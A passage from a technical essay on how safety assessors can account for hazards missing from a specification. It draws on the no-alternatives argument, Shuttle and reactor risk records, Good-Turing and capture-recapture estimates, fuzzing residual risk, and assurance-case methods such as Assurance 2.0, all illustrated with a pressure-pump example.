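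Magnus's doubt about generalizing from the historical record still applies. If reasoning by elimination failed in 90% of the cases that historians examined, one might infer a 90% chance that it will fail in the next case. He thinks this is possible in principle but unlikely to work, because the cases probably don't form a homogeneous reference class. The reasons it is hard to list every possibility differ from one field to another, and they must also differ between a fuel system, a cryptographic library and a pump.

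### Searching hard and finding nothing

Suppose the pump company brings in outside experts for three months to look for missing hazards, and they find none. That should count for something, and Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, prove that it does, for theories. Let T be the claim that a theory fits all past and future observations, and F the fact that scientists have looked hard for an alternative and failed to find one. Under their assumptions,

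P(T | F) > P(T)

The connection depends on the unknown number of alternatives. The fewer there are, the more likely a search is to find none, and the more likely it is that scientists have already found a theory that works. Finding none therefore raises the probability that there are few alternatives and the probability that scientists have found a theory that works. The proof allows for infinitely many alternatives, provided nobody is certain that there are infinitely many.

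A search may also fail because the problem is too difficult for the people searching, and failure is evidence of that too. How much the probability rises depends on which explanation the failure supports more.

For example, suppose the pump's assessor thinks the hazard list is equally likely to be complete or to be missing three hazards. The assessor also thinks the experts are equally likely to be good at finding missing hazards, with an 80% chance of finding each one, or bad at it, with a 5% chance.

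| What the assessor knows about the experts | Probability that the list is complete after they find nothing |
|---|---|
| They are good at finding hazards | 0.99 |
| They could be either | 0.70 |
| They are bad at finding hazards | 0.54 |

In the middle row, the probability that the experts are bad at finding hazards also rises, from 0.50 to 0.65.

The original proof assumes that the difficulty of the problem is independent of the number of alternatives. This is doubtful for hazards, since a complicated plant probably has more of them and they are harder to find. *A note on "The no alternatives argument"* (2014) proves a more general theorem without that assumption. But a clean review can then be weak evidence that the list of hazards is complete. If hazards are missing only from lists for plants where the experts would be bad at finding them, a clean review raises the probability of a complete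 list from 0.50 to just 0.54.

Tushar Menon objected that the no-alternatives argument has real force only if one adjusts the starting probabilities implausibly. Dawid (2021), in *Does the No Alternatives Argument need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, replied that the probabilities it needs are plausible in a successful research field. Dawid and colleagues had already suggested taking them from experience, on the grounds that if similar theories in the same research programme turned out to have few alternatives, a new theory probably does too.

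Research on supersymmetry, the hypothesis that every known particle has a partner with a different spin, shows how much such a starting point can matter. After the Large Hadron Collider had found no such partners, Dawid and Wells (2024) calculated in *A Bayesian Model of Credence in Low Energy Supersymmetry* how much this should lower confidence in the hypothesis. Requiring the starting probabilities to reflect the field's past success at prediction, they found that optimists should become moderately less confident and pessimists should hardly change their minds, so their disagreement largely remains. Two pump assessors may likewise still largely disagree after a clean review if one expects most lists to be complete and the other expects most to have gaps.

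### What "no alternatives" leaves out

Oriti (2017), in *No alternative to proliferation*, rejects the no-alternatives argument. He works on quantum gravity, where experiments give little guidance, and he says it is never true that a whole community has tried for long enough and come up with only one explanation. In his view, people who say there are no alternatives usually mean none that are as well developed or that meet their requirements. Their claim therefore reflects an earlier judgement, and using it as new evidence for the theory strengthens a consensus without examining the reasons for it.

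This criticism applies fully to hazard reviews. "We found no further hazards" often means that the reviewers found none they considered worth including. For example, someone may have mentioned frost, and the others may have replied that the sensor tube is indoors. The clean result then already includes their judgement about frost, so an assessor who treats it as independent evidence of completeness counts that judgement twice. The assessor should see the rejected hazards and the reasons for rejecting them.

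Oriti's remedy is to produce as many rival theories as possible and develop them far enough for a fair comparison. He worries that the no-alternatives argument would discourage this. A safety team reassured by one clean review may similarly stop looking for gaps. But following his advice also strengthens the argument when a search finds no alternatives, because a clean review changes the probability much more if the reviewers tried hard to find gaps.

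In *Inductive reasoning about unawareness* (2013), the economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin show that in standard logical models of belief and awareness, a person cannot believe that there are propositions of which they are unaware. They argue that the person can still have inductive support for this claim, both from having become aware of things they had not considered before and from seeing that other people are unaware of things the person knows about.

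An engineer may have both kinds of evidence. She may remember adding a hazard to an old list after an incident at the plant, and she may notice that a rival company's list omits frost. It would be odd for her to believe that her current list is the only complete one. Like Stanford's argument, this supports the claim that something is missing, but it doesn't determine how much risk the missing hazards carry, which is what a regulator needs to know.

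### Looking back at the Space Shuttle

Engineers have tried to measure that risk by comparing the calculated probability of disaster with a better estimate made later. Benjamin and colleagues did this for NASA, to find out how large a safety margin a new spacecraft needs for what they call "unknown and underappreciated" risks. An underappreciated risk is one that people know about but underestimate. NASA routinely includes a reserve in its budgets and mass estimates, but it had included none in its calculated probabilities of losing a crew. Comparing a calculated probability directly with the permitted limit assumes that the unknown risks are small.

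Their main evidence is a model of the Shuttle's risks that NASA built after the loss of Columbia in 2003. Other analysts had applied it to past flights, using the design as it stood at each launch but everything engineers had learned since. This gave a 1 in 12 probability of losing the crew on the first flight.

Benjamin and colleagues then estimated what a detailed analysis would have given at the time. They replaced two probabilities in the retrospective model, for debris strikes during ascent and for failure of the solid rocket motors, with present-day values, as if the Challenger and Columbia accidents had not occurred. The full risk was about five times this estimate just before the 25th flight, on which Challenger was lost, and about three times the estimate before the 87th. A ratio of five means that the unknown and underappreciated hazards together posed four times as much risk as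 the hazards engineers had judged correctly.

Both numbers in each ratio depend on a model. The present-day value for the rocket motor describes a motor that engineers redesigned after Challenger, so it is only a proxy for what analysts would have believed before the accident. The method also adds only the hazards that caused the two accidents. If the Shuttle had a third serious hazard that never caused a loss and was never discovered, the true ratio was higher.

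Comparing the predictions with what happened avoids relying on the retrospective model. The Shuttle flew 135 times and lost two crews, a rate of about 1 in 68 flights. The table shows this rate divided by each prediction that Benjamin and colleagues list.

| Prediction | Probability of losing the crew | Observed rate divided by prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1982, engineering judgement | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 148 to 15 |
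| 1983, based more on failure data | about 1 in 35 | 0.5 |
| 1995, NASA's first in-house analysis | 1 in 131 | 1.9 |
| 1998, unpublished analysis | 1 in 234 | 3.5 |
| 2003 to 2010, full analyses | 1 in 90 to 1 in 61 | 1.3 to 0.9 |

The 1982 and 1983 predictions were for the same vehicle, but one was far too low and the other was too high by a factor of about two, so the ratio depends on the analyst as much as on the hazards. The last row doesn't test foresight, because those analysts already knew about both accidents. With only two losses, the record is compatible with an underlying rate anywhere from about 1 in 560 to 1 in 19, a range that includes every prediction after 1982.

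Benjamin and colleagues classify the risks behind both accidents as underappreciated rather than unknown. Before Challenger, engineers knew that the rubber O-rings sealing the rocket joints could fail in the cold. Before Columbia, they knew that foam from the tank could damage the orbiter. They underestimated both risks, partly because earlier flights had succeeded. We can therefore learn little from the Shuttle ratios about hazards that nobody had thought of. The ratios are still relevant to a specification, because a requirement left out after engineers dismissed a hazard is missing just as if they had never thought of it.

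### Rockets and reactors

Benjamin and colleagues also looked at 19 launch vehicle families that entered service between 1957 and 1999. On average, about 28% of the first few launches failed, compared with about 7% of all launches. Atlas had its first ten failures within 19 flights.

For most of these rockets nobody had calculated a risk in advance, so the long-term failure rate has to stand in for the prediction. It is a rough substitute, because an early rocket may explode from bad assembly, which is a well-known hazard, and a late failure can have a cause nobody foresaw. As Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge, the result for any one rocket also depends on how its initial failure rate is calculated. They based that rate on the number of launches it took to produce ten failures, which leaves out any rocket reliable enough to have had fewer than ten.

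Nuclear power has both a calculated accident rate and a long operating record. The best-known early calculation is in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975, which analysed two American reactors and put the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. By the time of the Fukushima accident in 2011, the world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years. How inaccurate the calculation was depends on what one counts.

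| What counts | Number | Observed rate per reactor-year | Multiple of 1 in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima | 3 | 1 in 4,800 | 4 |
| Reactors, since three melted at Fukushima | 5 | 1 in 2,900 | 7 |
| The same, plus partial melting at Fermi 1 and twice at Saint-Laurent | 8 | 1 in 1,800 | 11 |
| Three Mile Island alone, against about 3,600 American reactor-years | 1 | 1 in 3,600 | 6 |

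Each row has its defenders. One tsunami caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima, which is a reason to count them as one accident, though a regulator who licenses reactors one at a time has a reason to count three. Many Western engineers leave out Chernobyl because its Soviet design was very different from the two reactors in the study. There is also a case for leaving out Fermi 1, an experimental breeder reactor. Others would object to comparing any of these counts with a 1970s calculation for two particular plants.

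If the true rate had been 1 in 20,000 everywhere, the probability of three or more accidents in 14,500 reactor-years would have been about 4%. The world record is therefore fairly strong evidence that the rate was higher. At the same rate, the probability of one accident in the 3,600 American reactor-years would have been about one in six, so the American record is only weak evidence.

In nuclear accidents too, someone had usually known of the hazard beforehand. A valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1977, in much the same way as at Three Mile Island two years later. Soviet engineers had seen in 1983 that inserting the control rods of a Chernobyl-type reactor could briefly increase its power. The company that ran Fukushima had calculated in 2008 that a tsunami of more than 15 metres could reach the site.

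### A multiplier for software

Nobody appears to have published a comparable ratio for software. Such a ratio needs a prediction, and assessors hardly ever state a probability that a specification is wrong. The survey of certifiers that Rushby and colleagues proposed in 2014 would have supplied some of these probabilities.

The existing figures can't fill the gap. The strict count of verified systems gave 0.22, about a thousand times Rushby's 2.1 × 10⁻⁴, but that ratio means very little because his figure leaves out wrong requirements and was never a prediction about those systems.

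A less obvious problem with borrowing a ratio from spacecraft is that the estimated risk from missed hazards falls whenever the listed risk falls, even if nobody has learned anything new about missing hazards. Suppose the pump company calculates a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that the pipe bursts because of a listed hazard. With the Shuttle's ratio of five, the total becomes 1 in 2,000, of which 4 in 10,000 comes from hazards that the analysis missed or misjudged. Now the company proves its program correct and adds a second valve, which cuts the listed risk to 1 in a million. The same ratio puts the missed risk at only 4 in a million. It would be more reasonable to keep the missed risk at 4 in 10,000 until someone improves the list. The total would then be about 1 in 2,500, so the proof and the second valve would have made little difference.

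This matters most for verified systems, because proof reduces the known risk, and a multiplier then lowers the estimate of the unknown risk without justification. An assessor should therefore use the amount of risk that was missed in past systems, rather than its ratio to the known risk. But an amount is even harder to transfer, since a missed risk of 1 in 20 per flight for an early spacecraft has no obvious equivalent for a pump.

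With those reservations, history gives a number for unlisted hazards as a group, without anyone having to describe any of them. In the records above, the ratio is about three to five for the Shuttle in its years of service, four for new rockets and four to eleven for reactors. Multiplying the pump's original 1 in 10,000 by these ratios gives totals between about 1 in 3,300 and 1 in 900, a narrower range than one might expect.

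The assessor then has to explain why the pump belongs with any of them. The pump is far simpler than a spacecraft, which suggests a smaller ratio, but its maker is a small company without NASA's resources, which suggests a larger one. Its hazard analysis may be as careless as the 1982 Shuttle estimate or as careful as the 1995 one. Methods for choosing a reference class of systems, such as pooling, would also work here, but they need records, and the available records cover one Shuttle, 19 rocket families and a handful of reactor accidents. A class of pump controllers with a calculated risk and twenty years of follow-up would be much better, but no regulator seems to have started one.

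## Can the number of hazards still missing be estimated from those already found?

In the early 1940s the naturalist Alexander Corbet, back from two years of trapping butterflies in British Malaya, asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species he could expect from a second trip. Eriksson (2026), in *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*, uses the story to separate three questions. The first is the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species, which statisticians call the missing mass because it is the total probability of all the species not yet seen. The second is how many new species a second trip of a given length would add, and the third is how many species exist altogether. For software, the second and third correspond to the number of bugs that users will run into in the next year and the number of bugs in the program.

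A regulator would most like to know how many hazards exist in total and whether any could burst the pipe, but the missing mass is much easier to estimate.

### Hazards reported once

Suppose the plants that use this type of pump have sent in 200 reports, each about one hazard. The reports cover 40 different hazards, 12 of which appear only once. How likely is the next report to be about a new hazard?

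Pick one of the 200 reports at random and pretend that it arrived last. It would have been news if none of the other 199 named the same hazard, and this is true of exactly 12 reports. So the chance that the last report brought a new hazard is 12 in 200, or 6%. If the reports are independent draws from a source that doesn't change, their order is irrelevant, and report 201 is in almost the same position as report 200. In general, with N reports and n₁ hazards reported exactly once,

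P(next report names a new hazard) ≈ n₁ / N

This is the Good-Turing estimate. According to *Predicting the Unpredictable* (Zabell, 1992), Alan Turing seems to have been the first to see how informative such counts are, while he was breaking codes at Bletchley Park, and his assistant I. J. Good published the theory in 1953.

Algebra confirms the shortcut. If each report names a hazard with probability p, that hazard appears in exactly one of N reports with probability Np(1 − p)ᴺ⁻¹. Summing this over all hazards and dividing by N gives Σp(1 − p)ᴺ⁻¹, the chance that a report names a hazard missing from the N − 1 before it. This holds however many hazards exist and however common they are.

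The estimate is rough for a record this short. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts its worst-case mean squared error between 0.6080/n and 0.6179/n, where n is the number of reports. With 200 reports, that is a typical error of about 5.5 percentage points. The pump record is probably not the worst case, but the count of 12 would still vary by three or four between batches of 200, which moves the estimate by nearly two points.

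### What the 6% refers to

The 6% is the chance that the next report describes a hazard that no earlier report describes. The specification may already cover that hazard. If engineers had written requirements for 8 of the 12 hazards before anyone reported them, only 4 were missing from the specification when first reported. The same argument then gives a chance of 4 in 200, or 2%, that the next report describes a hazard missing from both the earlier reports and the specification.

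Neither figure is the chance that the pump has a fatal hazard missing from its specification. A hazard that accounts for one report in 10,000 has a 98% chance of not appearing in the first 200. If it is missing, it adds only 0.01 percentage points to the missing mass, whether it would stop the pump for an hour or kill someone. The estimate could therefore be close to zero even if the plant certainly had a fatal hazard of this kind. The reports also come from people who noticed a problem and survived to report it.

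The estimate also depends on how hazards are divided into kinds, which is another form of the reference class problem. Someone who files "sensor tube frozen" and "sensor tube blocked by wax" separately may have two hazards reported once each. Filing both as "sensor tube blocked" gives one hazard reported twice, and n₁ falls by two. If the reports are detailed enough that all 200 are unique, the estimate is 100%.

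Zabell studies a rule that the English mathematician Augustus De Morgan proposed in 1838. If no species are known beforehand, then after N observations the rule gives a probability of 1/(N + 1) that the next one is a new species. This is the simplest case of the prediction rule that Schipper connected with bets, with θ = 1 and α = 0. Zabell shows that De Morgan's rule, though apparently arbitrary, follows from a natural way of representing ignorance about which species exist.

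For the pump, De Morgan's rule gives 1 in 201, about 0.5%, while Good-Turing gives 6%. The rule uses only the number of reports, so it would give the same answer if every hazard had appeared ten times. Increasing θ to about 13 would raise its estimate to 6%, but the assessor would need the reports themselves to justify that value.

Zabell explains that the opinions behind such a rule are about abundances, such as how common the most common species is and how common the second most common is. They don't help estimate severity, because how much harm a hazard does depends on which hazard it is.

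### How far ahead a record can reach

Good and Turing's idea extends from the next report to the next batch. Suppose a hazard turns up x times on average in 200 reports. The chance that it is absent from the first 200 and present in the next 200 is e⁻ˣ(1 − e⁻ˣ). Expanding the bracket gives e⁻ˣ(x − x²/2 + x³/6 − …), and these terms are the chances that the hazard appears exactly once, twice, three times and so on. The expected number of new hazards in a second batch of the same size is therefore about n₁ − n₂ + n₃ − …, where n₂ counts the hazards reported twice. For a batch r times as large, it is

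r n₁ − r² n₂ + r³ n₃ − …

Suppose that, besides the 12 hazards that appear once, 7 of the pump's hazards appear twice, 5 three times, 3 four times and 2 five times, and that the terms for more common hazards roughly cancel out. The next 200 reports should then bring about 12 − 7 + 5 − 3 + 2 = 9 new hazards. For the next 600 reports, the sum begins 36 − 63 + 135 − 243 + 486 and is useless, because a change of one in a small count can shift the answer by hundreds. Good and Toulmin warned in *The Number of New Species, and the Increase in Population Coverage*, which introduced the formula, that without some modification it fails once the enlarged sample is more than twice the original.

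Better formulas can predict further ahead, but only to a limit. *Estimating the number of unseen species* (Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu, 2015) constructs estimates that work for a new sample up to a multiple of the old one proportional to log n, where n is the size of the old sample, and proves that no method can do better. If the constant of proportionality were 1, using natural logarithms, a record of 200 reports would support predictions about the next thousand or so, about 5.3 times the record. A record of 2,000 reports would extend that range only to about 7.6 times the record.

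To see why some such limit exists, imagine two worlds that share the pump's 40 hazards. The second has 1,000 more, each causing one report in 10 million. In 98% of cases, 200 reports from the second world would include none of the extra hazards, so nobody could tell which world the reports came from. The next 10 million reports would reveal more than 600 new hazards in the second world and none in the first.

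Going beyond the limit requires an assumption about the rare kinds. Eriksson follows earlier work in assuming a power law, in which the number of species grows as a fixed power of the sample size. He estimates the power by dividing the number of species seen exactly once by the total number seen. For the pump this is 12/40, or 0.3, so if the reports grew tenfold, the number of known hazards would double to about 80. But this assumes that hazards too rare to appear in the record follow the same curve as those that did appear, which can't be confirmed from the record.

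### Two review teams

A new product has no incident reports, so the pump company could instead ask two teams to review the specification separately and compare the hazards they find. Ecologists estimate fish populations similarly, by marking the fish in one catch and counting the marked ones in the next, a method called capture-recapture.

Say the first team finds 30 hazards and the second finds 24, of which 18 are on both lists. The second team found 18 of the first team's 30, or 60%. If it finds 60% of all hazards, its 24 must be 60% of the total, so the total is 40:

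total ≈ (30 × 24) / 18 = 40

Together the teams found 30 + 24 − 18 = 36 different hazards, which leaves 4 missing.

The estimate is valid only if the teams work independently and every hazard is equally easy to find. Real hazards vary widely in how easy they are to find, and both teams tend to find the same easy ones. The overlap then makes the second team look more thorough than it is, so the estimated total is too low. For each of the three plants in this table, the expected lists contain 30 and 24 hazards, with 18 in common.

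| Hazards that exist | Chance that each team finds one | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| 40, all equally easy | 75% and 60% | 4 |
| 20 easy and 40 hard | easy: 90% and 90%; hard: 30% and 15% | 24 |
| 40 equally easy, and 100 that neither team could conceive | 75% and 60%; none | 104 |

The 100 inconceivable hazards in the last row could be 10 or 10,000 without changing either team's list. Capture-recapture estimates the number of hazards that such teams are able to find, so it leaves out frost if neither team's way of thinking about pumps would lead it to consider frost.

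Software engineers have tried the method on inspections, in which several reviewers read the same document or code. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, concluded that the method underestimates the remaining faults because software development doesn't fully meet its assumptions. *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models* adds that the estimates are sometimes extremely high or extremely low, so a project manager can't tell whether to trust a particular one. Teams that divide the work between them, for example, will find few of the same hazards, which raises the estimate. With 6 hazards in common instead of 18, the formula gives a total of 120.

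One remedy is a model that lets some faults be harder to find than others. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* reports that most evaluations recommended a model of this kind, which uses a technique called the jackknife. In its simplest form for two teams, it takes the number of distinct hazards found and adds half the number that only one team found. Here that is 36 plus half of 18, which raises the estimate from 40 to 45. This is better, but still well short of the 60 in the table's second row.

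The other remedy is to correct the estimate using past experience. Runeson and Wohlin (1998), in *An Experimental Evaluation of an Experience-Based Capture-Recapture Method in Software Code Inspections*, found that such a correction gave significantly better estimates in an experiment with C code. But *A comprehensive evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating software defect content* (2000) found theoretical limitations in adjusting the models by their relative error on other inspections, and its data confirmed them. For specifications, a correction would also need records of past reviews where somebody later established how many hazards the reviewers had missed, and nobody has collected such records.

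### Fuzzing as species discovery

Software testing should suit these methods much better, because a fuzzer can draw hundreds of millions of samples. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) treated each test input as an animal and the path it takes through the program as its species. He ran the fuzzer AFL on an image library, libjpeg-turbo. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had occurred exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was about 7 in a million. After a day it was about 8 in 10 million. AFL had found no crashes, so any crash would count as a new species, and the estimate is therefore also an upper limit on the chance that the next input causes one.

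The total number of paths implied by Böhme's figures was less steady. It fell from about 6,400 after 12 hours to about 5,200 after a day, yet AFL had found 5,392 by the end of the week. In a test of how well early coverage predicts later coverage, AFL had reached 70.5% of the program's statements after ten minutes. The forecast for five minutes later was 71.7%, but the actual figure was 83.3%.

The sudden rise happened because AFL keeps any input that reaches new code and makes variations on it, so the population it samples from keeps changing. Dividing by every input tried so far is then like Corbet moving to a new island and still dividing by all the butterflies he had caught on the old one. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) explains that the plain Good-Turing estimate is too low for a fuzzer that learns in this way. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*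 (Böhme, Danushka Liyanage and Valentin Wüstholz, ESEC/FSE 2021) proposes corrections. One counts only what has happened since the fuzzer last kept an input. Another makes a separate estimate for each kept input and averages them, weighted by how often the fuzzer picks each one. The averaging method did best, and the other sometimes still gave too low a risk.

Lee and Böhme then dealt with an error in the opposite direction. A single test input may reach a thousand pieces of code for the first time, and plain Good-Turing counts these as a thousand discoveries. In their illustration, this raises the estimate after 100 inputs to 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. Their method instead counts the inputs that reached code no other input reached, which gives 3 in 100. They tested both methods on eight programs, with the fuzzer's learning switched off. On the database program SQLite,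 the true chance of reaching new code averaged about 1 in 10,000. Plain Good-Turing was off by about 10 in 10,000 on average, and the new method by less than 0.2 in 10,000. On the image library libpng, the new method was hardly better than plain Good-Turing.

Hazards can also occur in clusters. Eriksson's extreme example is a region where all the animals live in one cave, so an explorer finds either all of them or none. If the pump's undiscovered hazards all occur only in a hard frost, and none of the plants has had one, 200 reports from mild winters could contain no evidence of them.

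Estimating the total remains hard even for fuzzers. In *Reachable Coverage* (2023), Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues studied week-long runs of 11 fuzzers on 32 programs and saw coverage levelling off in only one program. Every estimator they tried predicted "false peaks", totals that the fuzzer later exceeded. They cite the statistician Anne Chao, who considered a single figure for the total unreasonable and proposed estimating a lower limit instead. Her reason was that any number of species can fit into the missing mass if each is rare enough. In *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (2026), Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues plan to measure how much of the underestimation comes from the fuzzer's learning. They will use artificial programs built with a known total, since nobody knows the true total for real programs.

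Böhme's claims hold only for inputs the fuzzer can generate. If it never produces a certain kind of file, its results give no evidence about that kind, just as a review team's findings give no evidence about hazards the team can't conceive of.

### What a specification review can supply

A company can arrange some of the conditions for capture-recapture by keeping the teams apart, giving them different checklists, collecting their hazard lists before anyone talks, and deciding in advance what counts as one hazard. Hiring six small teams instead of two large ones shows more about how much hazards differ in how hard they are to find. The company can also delete ten requirements from a copy of the specification and count how many of the gaps each team notices, but this test only measures how well the teams find hazards that someone has already thought of.

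The company cannot make a review a random sample of the situations the pump will meet. Reviewers think of hazards in an order that depends on their training and on the last accident they read about, so the Good-Turing estimate for a review is at best the chance that the next suggestion is new. Incident reports come closer to a random sample, provided that plants keep using the pump in the same way. The company also cannot ensure that every missing hazard has some chance of being found, or learn afterwards how many were missing.

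Most of these failures make the estimated number of missing hazards too low, so a high estimate from well-separated teams deserves more trust than a low one. If the two teams' results are taken at face value, the first missed 25% of hazards and the second missed 40%. Each hazard then has a 10% chance of being missed by both, and the chance that none of the 40 was missed by both is 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%. An assessor who had put the probability of an unlisted error at 0.01 would find it hard to justify that figure without reason to think the missing hazards were trivial. If both teams had instead reported the same 30 hazards, the formula would give a total of 30 with none missing, and the assessor would need to check whether the teams had worked from the same checklist before relying on that estimate.

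## What can be claimed if no number covers unconceived hazards?

Suppose the pump company has to submit its safety case before anyone has thought of frost. Its engineers have listed 20 hazards, proved that the controller deals with each one, and calculated a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that one of them bursts the pipe anyway. One customer has cold winters, and the tube to its pressure sensor will eventually freeze. The company can still choose what to claim, and some claims will hold up better than others when the tube freezes.

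### A figure with a condition

The company could claim that the chance of a burst is at most 1 in 10,000 per year if the hazard list is complete. This claim stays true whatever happens at the cold plant, since frost only shows that the list was incomplete. But the regulator wants to know the chance of a burst without that condition, so the company needs a separate argument that the list is complete.

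In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) combine the two parts by the rule of total probability, as Ord and his colleagues did for the particle accelerator. The total risk is the risk if the argument is correct plus the risk if it is wrong, each weighted by the probability of that case.

The company can use this rule without estimating the probability that its argument is wrong. It can instead work out the largest probability the regulator could accept. Suppose the permitted risk of a burst is 1 in 1,000 per year.

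| Yearly risk of a burst if the list is incomplete | Largest acceptable probability that it is incomplete |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | any |

In the middle row, the regulator only has to judge whether the probability of an incomplete list is above or below 9%. That can be easy, for instance when two separate review teams have produced lists that barely overlap. But to choose the row, the regulator has to judge how dangerous an unlisted hazard would be.

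Nobody can inspect a list of hazards and see that it is complete, so the company would do better to make its claim conditional on the assumptions of its proof. Suppose it has proved that the real pressure in the pipe never stays above the limit for more than a second. The proof assumes, for instance, that the sensor's reading stays within 0.2 bar of the real pressure and that the motor stops when the controller cuts its power. A valid proof from true assumptions has a true conclusion, so if the pressure stays above the limit for more than a second, at least one assumption was false or the proof checker accepted a bad proof. The assumption about the reading would be false whether the error came from frost, wax in the tube, or a cause nobody has imagined.

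This helps because a proof rests on a limited number of assumptions, even though the possible causes of their failure are endless. Rushby notes that some verification systems, such as PVS, list every axiom and definition that a proof depends on. The company can then monitor the assumptions without knowing what might break them. For example, the controller can catch a frozen tube by comparing the reading with the power the motor draws, and stop the pump when the two disagree.

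The company can also weaken the assumptions. In his 2013 talk, Rushby describes resilience as a preference for weaker assumptions. These usually need a more complicated design, but formal verification can handle that. If the controller acts on the middle reading of three sensors, the company no longer has to assume that any particular sensor is right, only that at most one is wrong. The wrong one may behave in any way.

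A sceptic can reply that a hard frost would freeze all three tubes on the same night. Some hazards also fall outside the theorem, since a corroded pipe may burst well below the limit while every assumption holds. To turn the conditional claim into a probability, somebody still has to judge how likely the assumptions are to hold for twenty years, when unconceived causes could also make them fail.

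### Counting the doubts removed

Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, in *Eliminative Induction*, propose basing confidence in a safety case on the removal of doubts. Goodenough (2015), in *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, defines confidence as "absence of doubt". A specific reason why the argument might fail is called a defeater. For the pump, there could be:

- a doubt about a claim: the reading might stick while the pressure rises
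- a doubt about evidence: the gauge on the test rig might have been wrong
- a doubt about an inference: trials in a warm workshop might not show how the pump behaves outdoors

The Software Engineering Institute's *Perfect Argument — Imperfect World* (2015), a set of slides, applies the same scheme to formal proofs.

The measure of confidence is the number of defeaters eliminated out of the number considered. If the company identifies 20 and eliminates 18, the result is 18/20. This measure comes from a tradition that runs from Francis Bacon to L. J. Cohen, a philosopher who wrote about proof in law, and on Cohen's scale 18/20 is a grade. It is better than 15/20 for the same list, but it does not mean that the pump is 90% likely to be safe. Before the engineers have examined any defeaters, the grade is 0/20, which means that the claim has no support yet, whereas a probability of zero would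 mean that the pump is certainly unsafe. Rushby's slides note that the measure "doesn't behave like a probability".

A defeater that nobody has named does not affect the grade. Frost, for example, is missing from both the 18 and the 20. When somebody does think of it, the grade falls from 18/20 to 18/21, though the pump is no more dangerous. A careless company that thinks of five defeaters and eliminates all five gets 5/5, which looks better than 18/20. The grade also depends on how finely people divide the defeaters. If the engineers split one eliminated defeater, "the sensor fails", into four causes and eliminate each one, 18/20 becomes 21/23.

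A regulator could stop the careless company from gaining an advantage by giving every company the same list of doubts. On a standard list of 50, the careless company would score 5/50 and the careful one 18/50. A standard list makes the grades comparable and fits Cohen's scale better than letting each company write its own. It would still leave out any doubts its writers never thought of.

The method's effect on the people who use it may matter more than the count. BlackBerry QNX's *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* describes asking engineers to argue that the system is unsafe and to record every doubt. People tend to find support for whatever they set out to show, so this turns the bias towards finding faults. The paper is a software company's report on its own practice and doesn't compare these engineers with others who worked the usual way. Still, an engineer who has to argue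 that the pipe will burst will plausibly think of frost sooner than one who has to confirm that the controller handles 20 hazards.

### An argument that nothing new would overturn

Assurance 2.0, the method of Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, sets a stricter standard. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) requires a safety case to be indefeasible, which means that the developers have considered and answered objections so thoroughly that no credible remaining doubt could change the decision. They can stop looking for objections once they meet this standard. They must record each objection, called a defeater, and either answer it or accept it as a residual doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) judge the resulting case by its logic, its probabilities, the challenges it has survived and the risks that remain, and they argue that no single measure can replace these.

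In such a case the completeness of the hazard list is a sideclaim, a condition that has to be true for a step in the argument to work. The pump company argues that the pipe is safe because the controller deals with all 20 hazards. The sideclaim is that no other hazard matters, and the company supports it with evidence that a competent team did the hazard analysis following accepted practice.

Writing the sideclaim down is useful because the regulator can see which sentence frost would make false. The evidence for it is weaker because it concerns how people made the list. Rushby's slides compare this with the philosophical idea that knowledge is belief justified by a generally reliable method. To learn how reliable hazard analysis is, an assessor would have to count how often it has missed something, which requires a reference class.

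The claim that "no credible new information" would change a decision is also a forecast. The pump's assessors could sincerely have made it before the first hard winter. Whether it was true depends on who has to find the information credible. If it is the assessors at the time, the later frost doesn't make their claim false, but then indefeasibility describes how thorough they were, not how safe the pump is. If it is anyone who later learns the facts, the claim was false from the start and nobody could have known. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that indefeasible assurance is not certainty, so the first reading is probably closer to what assessors can deliver.

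The record of residual doubts can include the possibility of unconceived hazards. Each doubt is weighed by its likelihood and worst consequence, and developers must remove or reduce any significant one. They may keep minor ones if there are few enough, so ten unresolved warnings from a code analyser may be acceptable where a hundred are not. Bloomfield and Rushby also allow residual doubts about a missing part of the argument, and worries that nobody can trace to a particular place. The company could therefore write that it may have missed a hazard. But to leave this as a residual doubt, it has to show that the risk is small. The worst consequence is a burst pipe, so the likelihood has to be very low, and the company again has to choose a prior for the catch-all.

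*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), by Stephen Barrett and colleagues, reviews Bloomfield and Rushby's three kinds of residual doubt, which concern the logic of the argument, the evidence, and reasoning steps that are valid but fail in their context of use. Barrett and colleagues suspect that these don't cover advanced AI, and add contextual doubt, which comes from outside factors that the developer can't control. They call their analysis preliminary, but if specialists can leave out a whole kind of doubt, an assessor should hesitate to call any list of particular hazards complete. Bloomfield and Rushby also warn that assurance after the fact may be infeasible for machine learning, because such systems lack the designed structure that would give reasons to believe they are safe.

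### Trying to break the specification

A company can also look for gaps in its specification instead of arguing that there are none. Rushby challenges a specification by trying to prove statements that should follow from it and checking that statements that should not follow produce a counterexample. For the pump, the tool should prove "the motor stops within a second of a high reading" and find a counterexample to "the motor never runs". If it proves the second statement, only a pump that is always off can meet the specification.

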